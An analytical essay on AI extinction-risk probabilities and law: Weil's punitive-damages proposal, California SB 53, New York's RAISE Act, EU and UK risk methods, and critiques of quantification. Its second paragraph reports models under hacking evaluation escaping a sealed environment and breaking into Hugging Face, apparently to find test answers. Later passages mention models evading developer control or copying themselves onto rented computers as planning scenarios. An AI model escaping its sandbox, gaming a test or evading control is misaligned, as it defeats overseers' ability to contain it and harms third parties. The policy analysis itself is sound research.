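Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants AI developers to pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. Ordinary liability gives them too little reason to prevent one, because nobody can sue after extinction and a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt the developer before its victims were fully compensated. When an AI system does limited harm that could have been far worse, Weil would have courts compensate the victims and add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

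An incident from July 2026 illustrates what he has in mind. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment when the models found a way on to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, they seem to have been looking for the answers to the test. Customers' data were unharmed. Suppose Hugging Face sued and a court put the cost of the clean-up at 5 million dollars. Under ordinary rules OpenAI would owe no more than that, even if the same failure in a more capable system could have been disastrous.

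To add Weil's damages, the court needs a value for what might have been lost. At 10 million dollars a life, a round figure not far from those that American regulators use, the deaths of 8.2 billion people come to 82,000 trillion dollars. The court also needs the chance that failures of this kind cause extinction, and the number of smaller accidents over which to spread the cost. With a chance of one in a million and 100 accidents, the extra damages in each case are

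82,000 trillion × 0.000001 / 100 = 820 million dollars.

If the developer expects to pay this 100 times, it expects to pay a total of 82 billion dollars, which equals the expected loss from extinction. Each charge falls due while there are still courts to collect it. Weil's approach avoids two of the three senses of "incalculable", since each payment is bounded and at least a very rich company could make it. The third sense still applies, because the payment is proportional to a probability that nobody knows.

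| Chance that such failures cause extinction | Expected loss | Extra damages in each of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 82 million dollars | 820,000 dollars |
| 1 in 1 million | 82 billion dollars | 820 million dollars |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82 trillion dollars | 820 billion dollars |
| 1 in 10 | 8,200 trillion dollars | 82 trillion dollars |

The damages in the first line would be trivial for OpenAI, and those in the third would ruin almost any company. The total in the last line is about 70 times the world's annual output. Each side could find a respectable expert to support the line it preferred, since the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of almost four million. Those estimates covered the danger from all power-seeking AI systems, but the court would have to isolate the share that came from one kind of failure at one company.

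An insurer can avoid this problem by capping its policy. It then needs to know only how often losses will reach the cap, not how far they might exceed it. Weil's damages are meant to charge for losses above any cap, so the court can't ignore how large those losses might be.

If the court expected 10 smaller accidents instead of 100, the damages in each case would rise to 8.2 billion dollars. If the catastrophe came without any earlier accident, the developer would pay nothing. A company might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil proposes putting the heaviest damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but the court would then have to judge which accidents those are.

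American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages would rarely be acceptable at ten or more times the compensation. For a 5 million dollar clean-up, that limits them to about 45 million. Dividing 45 million by 82,000 trillion gives about 1 in 1.8 billion, so a court that kept to the limit would treat the accident as having at most that chance of causing extinction, whatever the evidence. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which here means the rest of humanity.

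Weil's best defence is that courts already use a probability of zero, in effect, when they award nothing for the risk of extinction, and hardly anyone in this debate believes the risk is zero. A rough figure could also be good enough for some purposes. Suppose the true chance is one in a million, and a 50 million dollar safeguard would halve both the number of accidents and the risk of extinction. If a court used a figure 100 times too low, the developer would still expect to pay 820 million dollars in all. The safeguard would save the developer 410 million of that, so the developer would buy it.

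A figure 100 times too high would do more damage. The developer would expect to pay $8.2 trillion and would probably abandon the product, even if its benefits far exceeded the real risk. Developers and their insurers would also have to guess which figure the next court would choose. A legislature could avoid much of this by setting a fixed charge for each type of near miss, as it does with fines. It would have to choose a reasonable charge, but nobody would need to prove in court how likely extinction was.

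## AI laws and risk registers: whether anyone governs by these numbers

If a legislature applied Weil's idea by setting a fixed charge for each type of near miss, it would put something close to a probability of extinction into law. California and New York have both legislated on catastrophic AI risk without doing so. Their laws can be used to test the view of Ewald, Dean and O'Malley that a risk calculation is a technique of government, a practical device for making people or events manageable. If p(doom) is such a technique, a budget, a licence, a premium or a legal duty should depend on it. One can check by asking who would have to do anything differently if the accepted figure rose overnight from 1 to 20 per cent.

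### Industries where a probability decides

A change like that would matter a great deal in aviation and nuclear power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples of limits that regulators set in those industries. American aviation officials say a failure that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. If engineers calculate one in 100 million for a new design, the manufacturer has to improve it. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

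Such rules need an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. Further study of a hazard can correct a wrong estimate, but it can't show which limit is right, because the limit is a decision about how much danger to accept. Regulators set very different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances allow a yearly chance of up to one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels allow no more than one in a billion. A hazard with a yearly chance of one in 10 million would be at a tenth of the British limit and 100 times the Swiss one.

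The British nuclear limits can be applied to AI because extinction would kill everyone, which makes each person's chance of dying that way equal to the chance of extinction. The yearly figures below spread each estimate evenly over the period it covers.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Per year | Under the British nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Allowed only after every reasonable reduction |
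| AI experts in the same tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
| Evan Hubinger, over 10% within ten years | More than 1 in 100 | Unacceptable |

The table implies that a regulator who adopted the experts' median would have to stop AI development until the risk fell by about three-quarters. The comparison is crude because it treats the whole AI industry as one nuclear plant.

### What the American laws measure

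California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the text, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

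The statute therefore addresses the fear behind p(doom) under loss of control. But a risk meets the legal definition once it involves 51 victims, and the statute adds no further duties even if it involves 8 billion. Whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" is a judgement about likelihood, but the legislature did not attach a figure to it.

The law assigns duties according to training computation and revenue, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. A developer with less revenue doesn't have to publish one, even if its own staff put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent. Large developers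 must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, though they must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks. A company could include a probability of extinction in its framework or leave one out.

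The law's text suggests why it uses these measures. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, considering whether a developer can tell before training a model that the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Engineers can count operations, and accountants can check revenue. If duties began at a 1 per cent chance of extinction instead, the whole industry would be exempt under the superforecasters' median estimate but covered under the experts'. Legislators could therefore prefer the current measures even if they were very worried about extinction.

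A probability might still matter under the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer tells the public that a model's risk is negligible but internally estimates it at 5 per cent. The state could use that estimate as evidence that the company didn't believe its public statement, without having to prove that 5 per cent was correct.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates an oversight office inside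 the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's insurers.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers will have to help pay for the office. The office's budget is tied to catastrophic AI risk, but a company owes money because of its revenue and computing power. If experts raised their estimates of the probability of extinction from 1 to 20 per cent, no more companies would have to pay. Dean's approach still explains part of this, since a count of computing operations makes developers governable by sorting them into those with duties and those without.

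### Europe, Britain and the companies

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under the Act, measures against such risks should reflect their severity and probability. Developers who sign the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 agree to define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to estimate the probability and severity of several kinds of harm, including loss of control. This is closer to requiring a p(doom) than the American laws come, but developers may give the estimate in words or as a score, and the code sets no probability at which they must stop.

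Britain's government ranks dangers by likelihood and impact in the national security risk assessment behind its public National Risk Register. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

Whether AI extinction clears the floor could therefore depend on which forecasters officials believe. For extinction from AI by 2030, the tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001 per cent, or roughly 1 in 8 million a year, far below the floor. The AI experts gave 0.02 per cent, or about 1 in 40,000 a year, above it. In practice the question does not arise, because the register treats AI as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure that can make other dangers worse, rather than as a possible sudden disaster.

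A high ranking would not guarantee good preparation either. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the British register from 2008 to 2020. Officials had planned for a pandemic, but not for one in which people without symptoms spread the virus, as happened with Covid-19.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company tests whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it can. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" but defined them by what models could do.

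According to Mengesha and colleagues, the thresholds published by 2026 differed substantially between companies, and outsiders had no reliable way to confirm that a model had crossed one. Anthropic's February 2026 framework made any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures. A rise in Hubinger's estimate would therefore not be enough to make Anthropic, his employer, slow down.

### Proposals for explicit limits

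Koessler and colleagues want companies to start with a limit on harm and work back to the capabilities that would exceed it. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Its analysts believe that 50 groups would like to carry one out, and that expert help would raise each group's yearly chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model would then add about

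50 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0045, or 1 in 220 a year.

That is 45 times the limit. Safeguards that block 98 per cent of attempts to get such help would reduce the added risk to 9 in 100,000, just under the limit. The company would therefore set its capability threshold at expert help with biological weapons, and require safeguards at least that effective before releasing a model that crossed it. If there were 500 such groups, the safeguards would have to block 99.8 per cent of attempts.

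A company that sets its risk limit before seeing the results has less room to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds. It can also use the same limit for cyberattacks and weapons. But once a product's release depends on a risk estimate, the people who calculate the estimate have a reason to make it low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack. They conclude that explicit limits should inform decisions but not settle them until the estimates are more reliable, and that regulators have the best claim to set the limits.

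The choice of baseline could also make a limit useless. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and releasing any one of them would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 1 percentage point. If each company measures only the risk its model adds to a world where the other four are available, each finds almost no added risk, and all five release their models. Koessler and colleagues warn of this reasoning and want regulators to define the baseline clearly.

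For loss of control, analysts have no groups to count and no past success rates. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), an earlier review, strongly recommended that AI companies use the Delphi method to pool experts' forecasts. The result would be more careful but still an opinion, and the table above shows how much a legal limit would magnify disagreements between experts. The superforecasters' and experts' estimates differ by a factor of eight, which is enough under the British nuclear limits to change the outcome from safeguards to a ban.

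### Planning without a probability

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments prepare for AI crises without estimating how likely they are. For example, officials can ask what would happen if an unreleased model copied itself on to rented computers. Somebody would have to notice, and an agency with the legal power to order a shutdown would have to take charge. Planners can check now whether those arrangements exist. This would resemble counterterrorism exercises, except that planners would choose what to rehearse more systematically.

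The choice of scenarios matters because planners tend to prepare for whatever they are already thinking about. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities it tried to build. Mengesha and colleagues instead start with four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each type they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each combination. They then judge whether a given government power would help, whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it.

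In a pilot, the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, so its rankings are illustrative. Coordination between institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most rules for setting priorities. Containing models already in use ranked higher when the team counted only actions that could stop a crisis outright. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government missing any one of them might fail.

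The method does not get rid of probabilities altogether. Seven of the team's 28 scenarios are existential, so a simple count gives existential scenarios a quarter of the weight. Adding ten cyberattacks to the list would cut that share to 18 per cent without any new evidence about AI. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the list acts as a hidden weighting. This hardly matters for cheap measures, such as naming the lead response agency in advance, but it matters more when ministers have to choose between an expensive system for shutting down data centres and better flood defences.

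Britain already has a process for such planning. In 2026 its government assessed 23 national response capabilities, an exercise that Mengesha and colleagues consider the only current British way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. If ministers use it for that purpose, they will be governing the danger without a p(doom), as one would expect from O'Malley's account of uncertainty.

### Letters, speeches and grants

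Warnings about extinction have clearly influenced politicians, but often these warnings included no probability. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

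The statement probably attracted more signatures because it gave no probability, so a scientist who thought the chance was 1 per cent and one who thought it was 50 per cent could both sign. The opening of California's SB 53 also gives no estimate of how likely catastrophic risks from AI are, though it cites testimony from legislative hearings and an expert report as evidence that AI could pose them.

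In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the next hundred years at one in six. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, note that the press reported the figure widely and repeatedly mistook it for the chance of extinction. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, referred to Ord when speaking of existential risks, and a think tank carried the advice of Ord's colleagues into government. A memorable figure may well have helped Ord to be heard, but that does not show that any rule or budget depends on it.

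Grants are the type of spending most likely to depend on a p(doom). By December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given 196 million dollars to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it concerned with extinction, and 99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. These totals, from Cremer and Kemp, don't show that any grant depended on a probability. The foundation's funding of the estimates themselves is better documented. It employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report and paid for the superforecasters' estimates of his premises. It presumably intended to use those forecasts, but it could also have funded work on AI risk because the danger was plausible and few others were giving it attention.

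### Whose values the estimates contain

Cremer and Kemp, who worked at research centres on existential risk, object less to the use of numbers than to the values built into them. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It assumes that a good future is one with the greatest possible total well-being, that technologically enhanced descendants could have better lives than present people, and that protecting the far future matters most. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include a future in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress. Most people would probably disagree, and they might be surprised that a probability of "existential catastrophe" included such a future.

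Values matter even more when researchers multiply a probability by what is at stake. If only people now alive count, as in Gowers's sum, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 8,200 lives. One low estimate in the field allows for 10¹⁶ future people, and with that figure the same cut is worth

0.000001 × 10¹⁶ = 10 billion lives,

more than the whole present population. The ethical assumption changes the result by a factor of more than a million, while the choice between a p(doom) of 1 and 20 per cent changes it by at most 20. Someone who accepts the larger population hardly needs an accurate p(doom) to conclude that extinction should come first.

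This objection is strong against using such sums to set public priorities, but much weaker against estimates of extinction alone. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of the far future. They want clearer definitions, methods closer to those of climate science and a larger role for ordinary citizens in deciding which risks to take. Their argument comes from democratic theory and risk analysis. Ewald says nothing is a risk in itself, whereas Cremer and Kemp think researchers could measure the risk better.

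Bareis and colleagues come closer to claiming that numbers confer power. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of probabilities and dates were very widespread. One paper, for instance, argued that building AI agents out of language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues say that such figures have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and turn authors into experts. They borrow the historian Theodore Porter's description of quantification as a "technology of distance".

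Porter's idea fits p(doom) only in part. He was interested in numbers that officials produce by fixed rules, so that strangers can rely on the result without trusting the official. Two accountants who follow the same rules should get nearly the same profit for a company, but two of Carlsmith's reviewers followed the same six steps and got answers that differed by a factor of almost four million. Anyone who relies on a p(doom) is still trusting the person who gave it, though the number may look as impersonal as an accountant's figure.

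In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) study stories about the future instead of numbers. They compare texts by MIRI, which warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. Their central idea comes from Sheila Jasanoff's work on the visions of a desirable future that groups share and institutions adopt. They argue that each camp treats the path of AI as largely fixed, and so narrows the policies people are willing to consider.

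The study examines only one text from each camp, so it can compare their stories but can't show how much any of them influenced a law. Still, the evidence from California suggests that stories had more influence than probabilities. Legislators there took up the fear that a model might escape its developer's control but left out the probability estimates.

None of these three critiques takes its framework from Foucault, although all of them share his readers' interest in who gains authority from an account of risk. A follower of Foucault could object that laws and budgets are too narrow a test, because Foucault was also interested in how people come to govern themselves. Perhaps a p(doom) helps to produce decisions like Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, or Jacob Tsimerman's choice to give up mathematical research for AI safety. But if anything that changes people's conduct is a technique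 of government, then sermons and novels are too, and the objection doesn't identify anything particular to probabilities.

### Use and truth

Proof that p(doom)s decided who received grants and which companies got licences would not show that the figures were wrong. Life insurers use mortality tables to set premiums, and governments use them to plan pensions. These tables are accurate, and they affect far more people than any p(doom) does.

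Mortality tables are accurate partly because insurers use them. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 people aged 60, and its table puts their chance of dying within a year at 1 per cent. It expects 1,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 31. If the true rate is 1.1 per cent, it should see about 1,100 deaths, more than three standard deviations above what it expected. The insurer would probably notice within a year, because it would be losing money. Nobody who publishes a p(doom) loses money like this for being wrong, so using the figure more would not correct it in the same way.

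Use can also make a number less reliable, as Koessler and colleagues fear when a company's estimate decides whether it can sell its product. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an even chance that a model is within the legal limit. An independent assessor would report that it is within the limit 90 per cent of the time if that is true, and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. After a favourable report, the regulator should be

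0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82 per cent confident.

If the assessor's bonus depends on the model's release, the two figures might be 98 and 90 per cent. After the same favourable report, the regulator should then be only 52 per cent confident, barely more than before. She has a good reason to ignore the report and commission another, but the bonus is not evidence that the model is dangerous.
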